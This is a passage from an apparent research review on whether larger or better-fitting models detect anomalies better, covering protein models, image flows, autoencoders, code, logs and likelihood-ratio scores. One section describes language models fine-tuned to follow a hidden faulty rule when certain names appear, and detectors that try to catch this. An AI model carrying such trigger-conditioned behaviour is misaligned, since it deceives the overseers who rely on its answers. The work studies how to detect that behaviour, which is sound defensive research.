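In the PTEN experiments, about 20% of the mutations were harmful, and the measurements formed two separate groups. The smallest ESM2 model scored most mutations close to zero, as if nearly all were harmless. The largest gave almost every natural amino acid a probability near one, leaving very little for the alternatives, so most scores were strongly negative. Only the 150-million-parameter model reproduced the two groups.

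Rank correlation depends only on order, so lowering every score by the same amount would not change it. It falls when the score differences that reflect harm become so small that other influences decide the order. In the following invented example, any change at one position destroys the protein, while changes at another are harmless. At each position, the model divides the probability not given to the original amino acid equally among the 19 alternatives.

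| Model | Probability of natural amino acid: vital position | Harmless position | LLR in bits: vital position | Harmless position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too uncertain | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.10 | −7.4 | −1.1 |
| Too certain | 0.999 | 0.9995 | −14.2 | −15.2 |

The moderate model scores mutations at the vital position as much more harmful than mutations at the other position. The other two models put the positions in the wrong order. For the model that is too certain, a difference of 0.0005 in probability changes the score by one bit, because the score compares the natural amino acid with alternatives that have almost no probability. The same difference changes the surprisal of the natural amino acid by less than 0.001 bits, so training to predict natural sequences does almost nothing to correct the order.

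To find out where the ranking goes wrong, Hou and colleagues separated the task of identifying the positions where mutations do most harm on average from that of ranking the 19 possible replacements at a single position. The hump appeared only for identifying positions. Ranking replacements improved steadily as the probability of the natural amino acid rose, but all models were poor at it, and none averaged a correlation above 0.3.

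Evolution preserves the same amino acid at vital positions across many species, so a protein's relatives show which positions matter. One simple method lines up the relatives and counts how often each amino acid occurs at each position. Its average correlation with fitness is about 0.36, and its performance doesn't peak in the middle. The same is true of the performance of EVE, a neural network trained separately on each family of related proteins. ESM2's probabilities agreed best with those of such models at moderate likelihoods, which is also where ESM2 predicted fitness best.

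A large model's high certainty is still informative on average. In the tenth of positions where the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 was most certain, an average of 9.0 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful, compared with 3.9 in the tenth where it was least certain. These figures were 8.5 and 5.3 for the smallest ESM2, and 12.8 and 1.6 for EVE. Pooled over many proteins, the largest ESM2 is better than the smallest at separating positions where mutations tend to be harmful from those where they don't, but much worse than EVE, which learned from one protein family.

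Hou and colleagues suspect that the models memorise some proteins, generalise to others and ignore the rest. A model that has memorised a protein predicts its amino acids from a stored copy, whether or not evolution preserved them. A large model can memorise some proteins while its average loss on held-out proteins still improves, so the loss may not reveal the problem.

Near-certainty is less of a problem if the task is only to notice that a sequence has changed. The natural protein has very low surprisal and every mutant has much higher surprisal, so the score gap is wide. It is more of a problem when some changes are harmless, because harmless mutants also score high. Similarly, a model that had memorised each office employee's routine would give a high anomaly score both to someone who saves a file in a new folder and to someone who copies it to a USB drive, so the ranking would not help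 an analyst decide which to investigate first.

### Why a model that fits worse can be closer to fitness

*Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason for the decline, arguing that even a perfect model of natural sequences would estimate fitness poorly. Natural proteins share ancestors, so a sequence may be common because it works well or because one successful ancestor left many descendants. In the paper's idealised model of evolution, a sequence's probability would reflect its fitness if every lineage had evolved independently for long enough, but real lineages have not.

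The researchers illustrate this with two harmless mutations that occur one after the other in the same lineage. Suppose a protein has A at one position and B at another. The first mutation changes A to a. Later, in a descendant with a, the second changes B to b. Nature then contains AB, aB and ab, but not Ab, even though all four work equally well. If the three existing types are equally common, the probabilities are as follows.

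| Sequence | Natural data | Model that treats positions separately | Fitness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| aB | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/4 |
| ab | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| Ab | 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

A perfect model of the data gives Ab zero probability, so it predicts that Ab is fatal. The simpler model cannot represent the link between the positions, so it fits the data worse, by 0.25 bits per sequence, but it gives Ab a nonzero probability. It diverges from the distribution based on fitness alone by 0.16 bits, compared with 0.42 bits for the data.

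A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the data's true distribution. Weinstein and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of models, if the models can match the fitness distribution more closely than they can match the data, then the best fit to the data is closer to the fitness distribution than the data are. The example meets this condition because a model that treats the positions separately can represent four equally probable sequences exactly but cannot reproduce the absence of Ab. The advantage disappears if the model is flexible enough to match the data exactly. The proof does not cover neural networks in general, so it only makes the effect plausible for them.

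They also prove that more data alone cannot solve the problem. Two sequences may be similar because they share a recent common ancestor or because both lie near a fitness peak. Under the standard assumption that the order of sequences in the dataset carries no information, even an infinite dataset is compatible with both explanations.

To test the argument on real proteins, the data's true distribution was estimated with a very flexible statistical model, which converges to that distribution as data accumulate and also measures the remaining uncertainty. Three existing models were then compared with the true distribution on how well they would predict fitness. The model that treats positions separately predicted it better than the true distribution in 35 of 37 laboratory experiments, EVE in 35 and a neural network called Wavenet in 36. The evidence was weaker for predicting which mutations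 cause human disease. Across 97 genes, the model that treats positions separately had a clear advantage over the true distribution in 31 and a clear disadvantage in 5. EVE had a clear advantage in 46 and a clear disadvantage in 4. Most genes had only a handful of known mutations to test on.

A further experiment gradually loosened the constraints on a neural network so it could follow the data more closely. As its fit to the data improved, its predictions of fitness usually got worse. The constrained network clearly outperformed the true distribution in 28 of the 37 experiments and clearly underperformed it in 6. This supports the argument more directly than a comparison of published models, which differ in many ways at once. But each network here learned from a single protein family, so the results don't show how much of the decline in ESM2 has the same cause.

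Hou and colleagues doubt that a better fit to the data can fully explain that decline. If it did, they reason, the likelihoods ESM2 assigns to whole proteins should agree with those from models of individual protein families, but the two are weakly related or unrelated. However, they use the family models as a guide to the true distribution, and Weinstein and colleagues' tests indicate that those models depart from it. Both explanations could also be true. A large model may reproduce accidents of ancestry in some proteins and memorise others, and either would make its likelihoods a worse measure of fitness.

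### Averaging over related proteins

If large models lose accuracy because accidents of ancestry affect their scores, removing that effect should restore the accuracy. *From Likelihood to Fitness* (Pugh, Nuñez-Valencia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Likelihood-Fitness Bridging, which averages a model's scores over related sequences that have evolved under similar selective pressures. It requires no retraining and only modest additional computation.

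The method assumes an idealised process in which sequences drift at random while selection pulls them back towards an optimum. Relatives share the optimum but drift partly independently, so averaging their scores preserves the effect of selection and reduces that of drift. For example, if drift adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 bits to each score, averaging over 16 relatives reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 bits. Real relatives share some of their history, so their errors are not fully independent and the improvement is smaller.

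Pugh and colleagues tested the method on large collections of laboratory experiments and on mutations with known effects on patients. It improved predictions across model families and sizes. It also reversed the plateau in larger protein models, making the largest ones the most accurate. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that larger models also tended to predict fitness better after researchers fine-tuned them on measured mutations. In both cases, the larger models contained useful information about harm that their raw likelihoods did not show.

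Averaging improves the predictions, but that doesn't establish why the raw scores fail. It would also reduce errors from memorisation, unless the model had memorised all the relatives in the same way, and Pugh and colleagues say the benefits seem to extend beyond correcting for drift. Requiring relatives to match at least 30% of the protein's amino acids worked best on average in *From Likelihood to Fitness*, but a commenter on the preprint suggested that the best threshold may differ between protein families. The method can't be used for a protein with no known relatives.

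## Experiments that vary model size

Researchers could directly test how size affects novelty detection, rather than mutation ranking, by training models of several sizes on the same data and scoring the same anomalies by surprisal. Most available experiments instead change how well a model fits without changing its size, use a different score, or compare models that also differ in training data.

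### Image models that fit worse and detect better

Li and colleagues, whose bell-curve example showed that the true model need not be the best detector, found the same conflict with real images. They used ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and took the features it computes just before assigning a class. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to these features, with one bell-shaped cloud per class, centred on the class average. All the clouds share a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features vary in each direction. The anomalies were photographs from ImageNet-OOD, which show things outside the 1,000 classes.

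The mixture fits best with the covariance estimated from the training data. Li and colleagues gradually blended this covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally variable. As they did so, the likelihood of normal test photographs fell and the AUROC for detecting anomalies rose steadily. The number of components and their centres stayed the same, so the experiment varied the model's fit rather than its size in the usual sense.

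An example with two features shows how a less accurate covariance can improve detection. Suppose normal data have a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and anomalies differ only by a shift of 4 in the first. The exact covariance scales each feature by its standard deviation, so random variation in the second counts as much as variation in the first, and the AUROC is 0.82. Using the identity matrix instead cuts the second feature's relative weight to one sixteenth of what it was and brings the AUROC close to the 0.855 that the first feature achieves alone. But if the anomalies differ by two standard deviations in the second feature instead, the exact covariance still gives 0.82 and the identity matrix only about 0.6.

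Another result from the same study supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues used labelled anomalies to select the most informative directions, this type of detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one collection of anomalies made detection worse on others, so normal data alone could not have identified them.

Li and colleagues varied the size of RealNVP flows trained on celebrities' faces. The models with the poorest fit were bad at detecting other photographs, but among the best-fitting models, the AUROC fell as the fit improved. This resembles the peak in protein models.

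In models that compress and reconstruct their input, the effect of capacity can depend on the architecture. Ispak, Tileylioglu and Akagunduz (2026), in *Variational Autoencoders for P-wave Detection on Strong Motion Earthquake Spectrograms*, trained such models on short recordings of P-waves, the first waves to arrive from an earthquake. P-waves were therefore the normal data, and background noise was the anomaly. They scored each recording by the correlation between it and its reconstruction. They varied the bottleneck, the number of values the model can use to represent a recording, and reported the average AUROC for each architecture.

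| Numbers in the bottleneck | Basic model | With skip connections | With attention | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.807 | 0.514 | 0.630 | 0.733 |
| 128 | 0.514 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.740 |
| 256 | no better than chance | 0.791 | 0.551 | 0.735 |

Skip connections carry detail around the bottleneck, while attention relates distant parts of the recording. Ispak and colleagues attribute the collapse of the basic model to over-generalisation, since a wide bottleneck lets it copy noise as well as P-waves. The model with skip connections contradicts a general rule, because it was close to chance at 64 and much better at 128. These two columns are also weak evidence, because their highest averages equal the best single result for each architecture and so probably come from one model each.

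Ispak and colleagues also describe a trade-off between reconstruction and detection. In a comparison of the best detector of each type, the attention model had an AUROC of 0.875 and the skip model 0.821, although the skip model's reconstruction error was less than a third of the attention model's. But the basic model doesn't fit the trade-off, because it had both the largest error and the lowest AUROC of the four.

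### Why small models are better at spotting machine-written text

Small language models show their most striking advantage on a task that resembles novelty detection but isn't. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 23 models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, could distinguish human writing from the output of an unknown language model. The machine-written text came from 15 generators, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Each test used 300 human-written passages and 300 machine-written ones, which the generators produced by continuing the first 20 tokens of the human passages.

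The detector compares a passage x with k altered versions of it, x̃₁ to x̃ₖ, in which another model has replaced some of the words:

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)

The researchers call this score curvature. It is high if the original wording is much more probable than similar alternatives. Language models tend to produce such wording, so the detector flags passages with high scores.

On text from ChatGPT, the OPT model with 125 million parameters reached an AUROC of 0.81, while the one with 6.7 billion reached 0.58. GPT-J, from another model family, has 6 billion parameters and reached only 0.45. On its own output, the larger OPT model reached 0.91, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 for smaller OPT models. Large models therefore detect text like their own but often miss text from other models.

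Longer training had a similar effect. The researchers tested copies of several Pythia models saved at different points in training. The final copy was consistently the worst detector and an intermediate one the best, and the difference was bigger in larger models. Since each comparison keeps the number of parameters fixed, size alone cannot explain the decline. When Oh and Schuler used Pythia to predict reading times, they found much the same.

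The small OPT model gives machine-written text a higher likelihood than human-written text, and the detector relies on this difference. The large OPT model fits human writing better, so it gives human-written text a higher likelihood than the small model does, and the difference disappears or reverses.

In novelty detection, the same change could be an improvement. If human writing is the normal data, machine-written text is the anomaly, and a surprisal detector should assign it a lower probability. The small model assigns it a higher one, and the large model reduces or corrects this error. Reversing the direction of any score changes an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.19 and one of 0.45 to 0.55. These figures are for curvature, but the study's likelihoods follow a similar pattern. The experiment is good evidence that a closer fit can remove a difference between two sources, but it doesn't show that small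 models are better at detecting improbable sequences.

Mireshghallah and colleagues point to earlier work that found the opposite effect of size. When researchers used the same curvature test to find out whether a passage was in a model's training data, larger models did better, probably because they memorise more. The best model size therefore depends on what the test is used to detect, even when the score is the same.

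A later result also limits the claim about machine-written text. The detector in *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles a text and measures how its perplexity changes. Replacing GPT-Neo with the smaller GPT-2 tended to make detection worse on texts altered to evade it, and especially on texts in several languages. The false-alarm rate also rose by 0.061. But GPT-2 learned from a smaller and less diverse collection of text and has a shorter context, so its smaller size may not be the cause.

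### Better predictions with little change in detection

In some experiments, a larger model predicts normal data better but is no better or worse at detecting novelty. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied four simulated robots whose sensor readings gradually drift from their true values. For each robot, Hong trained a world model, a network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. The networks had three layers and a width of 128, 512 or 1,024 hidden units.

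Each test lasted 1,000 steps, and from step 300 onwards Hong added a steadily growing error, or drift, to the velocity readings. Hong tried 16 rates of drift, with 80 runs for each condition, to find the rate at which detection became likely. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the mean squared prediction error during normal operation was 0.254 with the smallest network, 0.163 with the medium one and 0.145 with the largest. The rate of drift needed for detection barely changed with network size for any of the four robots.

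Hong's explanation is that the detector uses a relative score. It takes a moving average of the prediction error, subtracts the mean for normal data and divides by the standard deviation for normal data. A larger network has a smaller error, but also a smaller standard deviation.

However, dividing by the spread does not fully explain the result. Suppose a small network has a normal error of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and drift raises the error to 0.32, giving a score of 3. A larger network halves the normal error to 0.10 and the standard deviation to 0.02. If drift still added 0.12, the score would be 6 and the larger network would detect slower drift. The score stays at 3 only if drift adds 0.06. The unchanged threshold therefore suggests that the larger networks also reduced the extra error caused by drift, in about the same proportion as the spread. In the earlier comparison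 of constructed detectors, detector C's gap and spreads also shrank together.

Differences in prediction error also did not explain why detection was more sensitive for some robots than for others. The model of Hopper, a one-legged robot, had a normal error of only 0.002, but drift had to be faster for Hopper than for any other robot to be detected. HalfCheetah's model had the largest error of the four, yet HalfCheetah was among the robots for which much slower drift could be detected. Detection apparently depends more on how strongly a fault disturbs the predictions than on how accurate they normally are.

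Tsai, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *AnoLLM*, ran a test that more closely resembles the detectors for computer logs. They wrote each row of a table as text, giving the name and value of every column, and fine-tuned three sizes of SmolLM, a family of small language models, on half of the normal rows. The anomaly score was the row's surprisal, averaged over 21 random orders of the columns. For columns that contain free text, they divided the surprisal by the number of tokens.

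| Parameters | AUROC, six datasets with mixed kinds of column | AUROC, 30 mostly numerical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.803 | 0.884 |
| 360 million | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.812 | 0.861 |

The larger models did slightly better on the mixed data and slightly worse on the numerical data. The largest model differed from the others in more than size. It was pretrained on more text, and because memory was limited, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The two smaller models don't differ in these ways, but the larger of them, with 360 million parameters, still did slightly better on the mixed data and slightly worse on the numerical data. Even among the six mixed datasets, it was better on three, worse on two and equal on one.

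Tsai and colleagues suggest that the extra knowledge in larger models comes from text with little relevance to these tables, and they recommend the smaller models because they cost less to run. The way numbers were written mattered far more than model size, which changed the average AUROC by at most 0.023. With the 135-million-parameter model, the AUROC on the numerical data was 0.884 when they rescaled each number and rounded it to one decimal place, 0.800 when they left it unchanged, and 0.752 when they replaced it with a percentile group.

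### Small gains in finding vulnerable code

Larger models did somewhat better at finding security flaws in software. In *ANVIL*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) hid one line of a program at a time and had a code model fill it in from the surrounding lines. They expected vulnerable lines to differ more from the model's version, because most code in the training data is not vulnerable. Their anomaly score adds four parts: the mean surprisal of the original line, whether the model reproduced it exactly, how concentrated the model's probabilities were for the first token, and how complex the line is.

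They tested three families of code models with 0.5 to 33 billion parameters. The data were 256 vulnerable lines and 256 other lines from the same nine widely used C and C++ projects. The table shows the AUROC for two of the families.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.610 | – |
| 1.5 billion | 0.614 | – |
| 3 billion | 0.653 | – |
| 7 billion | 0.640 | 0.639 |
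| 13 or 14 billion | 0.641 | 0.663 |
| 32 billion | 0.656 | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that detection generally improves with size. Almost all of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Coder comes between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and a further tenfold increase adds only 0.003 to the AUROC. With 256 lines in each group, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.024. Differences between the models are more reliable than this standard error suggests because they all scored the same lines, but most of the differences between successive sizes in the table are still too small to interpret.

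Better predictions plausibly help here. A vulnerable line may differ from a safe one by a single character, such as ">=" in place of ">", and the difference stands out only if the model can predict which operator belongs there. The larger model would then lower the surprisal of correct lines more than that of faulty ones.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it did not compare model sizes using surprisal alone. The fourth part of the score, the line's complexity, has an AUROC of 0.556 on its own and is the same whichever model is used. Surprisal alone was a weak signal even with the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model. With the parameters and training data fixed, its AUROC was 0.518 with two lines of context, peaked at 0.604 with 300 lines, and fell to 0.576 with 500.

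More training data made no visible difference at 7 billion parameters. The researchers estimate that Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on about 314 billion lines of code and CodeLlama on 29 billion, yet their AUROCs are 0.640 and 0.639. The two families also differ in other ways. Some of the vulnerable lines may have been in the training data, so the researchers also tested the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama on flaws published after its training ended. Its AUROC was 0.686, which suggests that its results do not depend on having seen the flaws before. The researchers did not repeat this check at other sizes.

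### Comparisons that change more than size

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that anomalies were harder to detect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the less capable Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned both models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors, which used the models' internal features rather than surprisal, learned from easy questions with correct answers. They then had to pick out the prompts that call for the faulty rule among harder questions with new names. One standard detector, which measures how far the features lie from their normal average, had a mean AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama.

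The two models are almost the same size and differ in developer and training data, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count. The gap between them also depends on the task. Averaged over detectors, Llama's AUROC was higher on addition (0.932 against 0.864) but lower on questions about city populations (0.494 against 0.909).

Part of the difference arises because Llama learned the faulty rules less well. Johnston and colleagues left out cases where a model had not learned to behave differently at all, since there was nothing to detect. In the remaining cases, detection was generally poorer when the difference in behaviour was smaller. Weaker learning doesn't explain the detectors' failure on the population questions, where Llama had learned the faulty rule. The researchers leave open whether more training makes anomalies harder to detect in general, and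 cite earlier work by Bai and colleagues in which larger models made detection easier.

Yassine, Cagliero and Vassio (2026) report in *On Cost-Effectiveness of Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters matched and sometimes beat models with more than 70 billion at detecting anomalies in time series. The small models were designed to forecast time series, and the researchers flagged readings far from the forecast. Many of the large models were general language models that received the readings in a prompt. The result shows that a small specialised model can be enough, but it doesn't show whether making the same model larger would help.

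*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) found that larger models did better on computer logs. Small models labelled nearly every event as anomalous, while larger ones such as Mistral 7B were more precise but still flagged many normal entries. The models were prompted for a judgement, so their results depend on how well they follow instructions as well as on whether they know what is normal. Otsu and colleagues used surprisal to detect intrusions in logs, but their three language models came from different developers. Neither study isolates the effect of size on a surprisal detector.

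### The experiments sorted by outcome

| Outcome | Study and task | What varied | Anomaly score | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse with a closer fit | Li and colleagues, features of photographs | Covariance of a Gaussian mixture | Likelihood | AUROC rises steadily as the fit gets worse | Varies fit, not size |
| Worse with size and training | Mireshghallah and colleagues, machine-written text | 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters; training time | Curvature | On ChatGPT text, 0.81 for the smallest OPT model and 0.58 for the largest | Flags the more probable text |
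| Poor at first, later declining | Li and colleagues, faces against other photographs | Several sizes of RealNVP | Likelihood | AUROC eventually falls as the fit improves | Relates detection to fit, not directly to size |
| Depends on architecture | Ispak and colleagues, earthquake recordings | Bottleneck of 64 to 256 numbers | Match between input and reconstruction | Basic model gets worse, skip model improves then dips, combined model stays level | Some averages probably rest on one model |
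| Little or no change | Hong, drifting robot sensors | 128 to 1,024 hidden units | Prediction error relative to its normal spread | Error falls, detection threshold barely moves | Small networks, one kind of fault |
| No consistent effect | Tsai and colleagues, tables written as text | 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters | Surprisal | 0.803 to 0.812 on mixed data, 0.884 to 0.861 on numerical data | Largest model trained differently |
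| Slightly better with size | Wang and colleagues, vulnerable code | 0.5 to 33 billion parameters | Surprisal combined with three other measures | 0.610 to 0.656 in Qwen2.5-Coder | Few lines, small differences |
| Suggests larger is better | *Luminol-AIDetect*, machine-written text | GPT-2 or the larger GPT-Neo | Perplexity after shuffling | GPT-2 worse on altered and multilingual text | Training data and context also differ |
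| Suggests larger is better | *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, computer logs | Small and larger language models | Answer to a prompt | Larger models more precise | Does not use surprisal |
| Suggests smaller can be enough | Yassine and colleagues, time series | Under 1 billion or over 70 billion parameters | Forecast error or answer to a prompt | Small models competitive | Kind of model and method also differ |
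| Suggests more capable is worse | Johnston and colleagues, faulty answers | Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B | Distance between internal features | 0.816 for Mistral, 0.741 for Llama | Nearly equal sizes, different training |

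## Alternatives to raw likelihood when the model is large

A developer who already has a large model can often improve detection by changing the score instead of the model. The alternatives below compare the model's likelihoods with those of another model, flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, adjust the model's predictions, or use its internal features. Each relies on an assumption about how anomalies differ from normal data, and fails when that assumption is false.

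### Subtracting a second model's surprisal

A likelihood ratio cancels whatever makes a sequence easy or hard to predict for two models alike. In bits per item, the anomaly score is the surprisal under the main model minus the surprisal under a reference model:

ratio score = s_main(x) − s_ref(x)

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its own logs and uses the original base model as the reference.

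| Sequence | Tuned model (bits) | Base model (bits) | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 2.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Normal | 2.2 | 3.0 | −0.8 |

Raw surprisal under the tuned model wrongly ranks the anomaly as more normal than the normal sequence. The ratio score ranks them correctly, with a gap of 0.9 bits, because fine-tuning made the normal sequence much easier to predict and the anomaly slightly harder.

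The gap in the ratio score equals the main model's score gap minus the reference model's, which here is −0.1 − (−1.0) = 0.9. A reference that wrongly assigns anomalies lower surprisal than normal data therefore corrects the main model's ranking. If the reference assigns anomalies higher surprisal, subtracting it removes part of a useful gap.

A stronger base model can also be a worse reference, because the ratio loses its signal if the reference predicts normal data as well as the main model does. Suppose the company switches to a base model trained on many similar logs, which predicts the normal sequence at 2.2 bits, while all other figures stay the same. The normal sequence's ratio score rises from −0.8 to 0, and the gap shrinks from 0.9 bits to 0.1. If the new base model reached 2.1 bits, the gap would disappear.

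### References built from the normal data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues made a reference model without collecting new data. They assumed that a sequence consists of a background, which follows general statistics, and patterns specific to the normal data. To train the reference model, they randomly replaced letters in the training sequences, usually 10% to 20% of them, with other letters. This destroys many of the specific patterns but preserves much of the background. The ratio works if both models predict the background equally well and the main model predicts the specific patterns better.

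Their main test used fragments of bacterial DNA, each 250 letters long. The normal data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the anomalies from 60 classes discovered after 2016. A recurrent neural network, which predicts each letter from those before it, reached an AUROC of only 0.626. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. Using the background model as a reference raised the AUROC to 0.732. Also penalising large weights in the background model, which keeps it from learning the specific patterns, raised the AUROC to 0.755.

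The gains on images were larger. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 with clothing as the normal data and digits as the anomalies, and from 0.095 to 0.93 with photographs as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies.

These results depend on choices that an operator may find hard to reproduce. Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on other anomalies, such as 60 classes of bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they report that simulated anomalies can also be used. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.064 for the same method on photographs and house numbers, a figure taken from earlier work. The main models or the background models may have differed, but a method that can score either 0.93 or 0.06 on the same two collections needs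 careful checking.

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding noise lacks a principled justification, and that many images don't divide neatly into background and content. As a reference they used their restricted image model, which predicts each pixel from its close neighbours. They treat the full model's probability as proportional to the product of a local part and a non-local part:

p_full(x) ∝ p_local(x) × p_non-local(x)

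Dividing the full model's probability by the local model's then leaves the non-local part, which should reflect shapes and objects. The gaps in the table come from the reported mean surprisals, in bits per pixel or colour value, for a local model with a horizon of 3.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Gap under the full model | Gap in the ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | −1.28 | +0.12 |
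| Clothing | Japanese characters | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Photographs | House numbers | −0.99 | +0.13 |
| Photographs | Faces | +0.21 | +0.11 |

The ratio corrects all three reversals. For faces, where the full model already had the right order, it halves the gap. Detection could still improve there if the spread of the scores shrinks more than the gap does.

Zhang and colleagues point out that as the local model's view widens and it approaches the full model, the ratio becomes constant and therefore useless. This begins to happen in their horizon experiment with clothing. With digits as the anomalies, the gap in the ratio score falls from 0.35 bits to 0.09 as the local model's horizon increases from 1 to 5.

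Leaving out the uninformative part of a record is simpler than modelling it, if someone knows which part that is. Angdembay did this with the insider-threat logs by scoring only the tokens that record behaviour. This raised the average AUROC from 0.684 to 0.851 when each insider's days of misuse were compared only with the same person's normal days, with improvements for 58 of 70 insiders. The profile still affected the result, because the model conditions on it when predicting behaviour. Replacing a day's profile with another employee's raised the surprisal of the same actions.

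### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio from the worked example. Neyman and Pearson's best test requires the distribution that anomalies come from, which is unknown, so the method uses the base model as a substitute. The researchers argue that anomalous text is usually still meaningful language, so a general language model is a better guess than treating all strings of characters as equally likely. Many developers already have both the base and finetuned models, so the method often needs no further training, but it does require computing every sequence's likelihood under both models.

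The researchers tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the first four rows of the table, the anomalies are texts on other subjects or unfamiliar kinds of requests. In the last three rows, the anomalies are spam, and the researchers fine-tuned the models only on legitimate messages.

| Normal data | Likelihood, 7 billion | Ratio, 7 billion | Likelihood, 13 billion | Ratio, 13 billion |
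|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, against short film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD requests | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS requests | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.942 | 0.995 |
| CLINC150 requests | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.820 | 0.915 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.992 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.941 |
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 0.810 |

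The first row exaggerates the advantage of the ratio. The newsgroup posts are much longer than the film reviews, so dividing surprisal by the number of tokens would probably have removed much of raw likelihood's failure. The requests are a better test, and the ratio clearly helps there.

The ratio does worse than likelihood on text messages and slightly worse on SpamAssassin emails. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the spam isn't ordinary language. Text-message spam contains deliberate misspellings, and the emails contain technical headers. Fine-tuning may also teach a model features that normal messages share with spam. If learning the abbreviations in text messages lowers the surprisal of a spam message from 6 bits to 5, its ratio score is −1.0. That would rank it as more normal than the normal sequence in the worked example, although raw surprisal would easily detect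 it.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Trust the Typical* that the method assumes the base model covers all possible anomalies. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on examples of spam, the smaller model's AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000. But this is no longer novelty detection, because the detector was trained on the kind of anomaly it is meant to detect.

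The evidence on size is mixed. Jin and colleagues had earlier found that the same ratio, calculated with the much smaller GPT-2, did worse than their own detection method. With Llama 2, the ratio beat that method on all three sets of requests, so it may need a capable model. But going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference on requests and made the ratio do worse on two of the three spam collections. This decline could have happened because the reference model had become too good at predicting normal messages, but the published AUROCs can't confirm that.

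The ratio can also do poorly on short inputs. For a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, it detected general reading-comprehension questions with an AUROC of only 0.21. Having the model answer each question and calculating the ratio for the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.74. With a model fine-tuned on law, this second score reached only 0.39, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.91. An operator without examples of anomalies would have had no direct way to tell which version to use.

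### Flagging scores that are too high or too low

A typicality test needs only one model. It flags a sequence if its mean surprisal is far from the normal average in either direction. In the file-server log, the exact model gives normal events a mean surprisal of 2 bits with a standard deviation of 1 bit. Over 100 independent events, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.1 bits. A program that opens 100 files in a row scores 1 bit per event, which is ten standard deviations below the normal mean. This run is the most probable single session of that length, but normal sessions almost never look like it.

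Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test for batches of M inputs:

| (1/M) × Σ s(x_i) − Ĥ | > ε

Here s is the total surprisal of one input and Ĥ is the average of s over the training data. The threshold ε was set by repeatedly drawing batches of M inputs from held-out normal data and choosing the value at which about 99% of these batches passed.

For Glow trained on photographs, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten, but only 1% of normal batches. With clothing as the normal data, it flagged 14% of pairs of digits and all batches of ten. Batches help because averaging narrows the spread of the scores. A security team could treat one account's sessions from the same day as a batch, but the normal sessions would dilute the signal from a single anomalous one.

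The test cannot detect anomalies whose scores have the same distribution as those of normal data. In the file-server log, a program that alternates between opening files and copying to a USB drive scores (1 + 3)/2 = 2 bits per event, exactly the normal mean. When Nalisnick and colleagues applied the test to a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of pictures of letters, even with 25 pictures in each batch. With a variational autoencoder and the same two collections, it flagged 99% of batches of two pictures, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the data. When Glow was trained on faces, photographs of animals and vehicles had an average score closer to the training average than new faces did.

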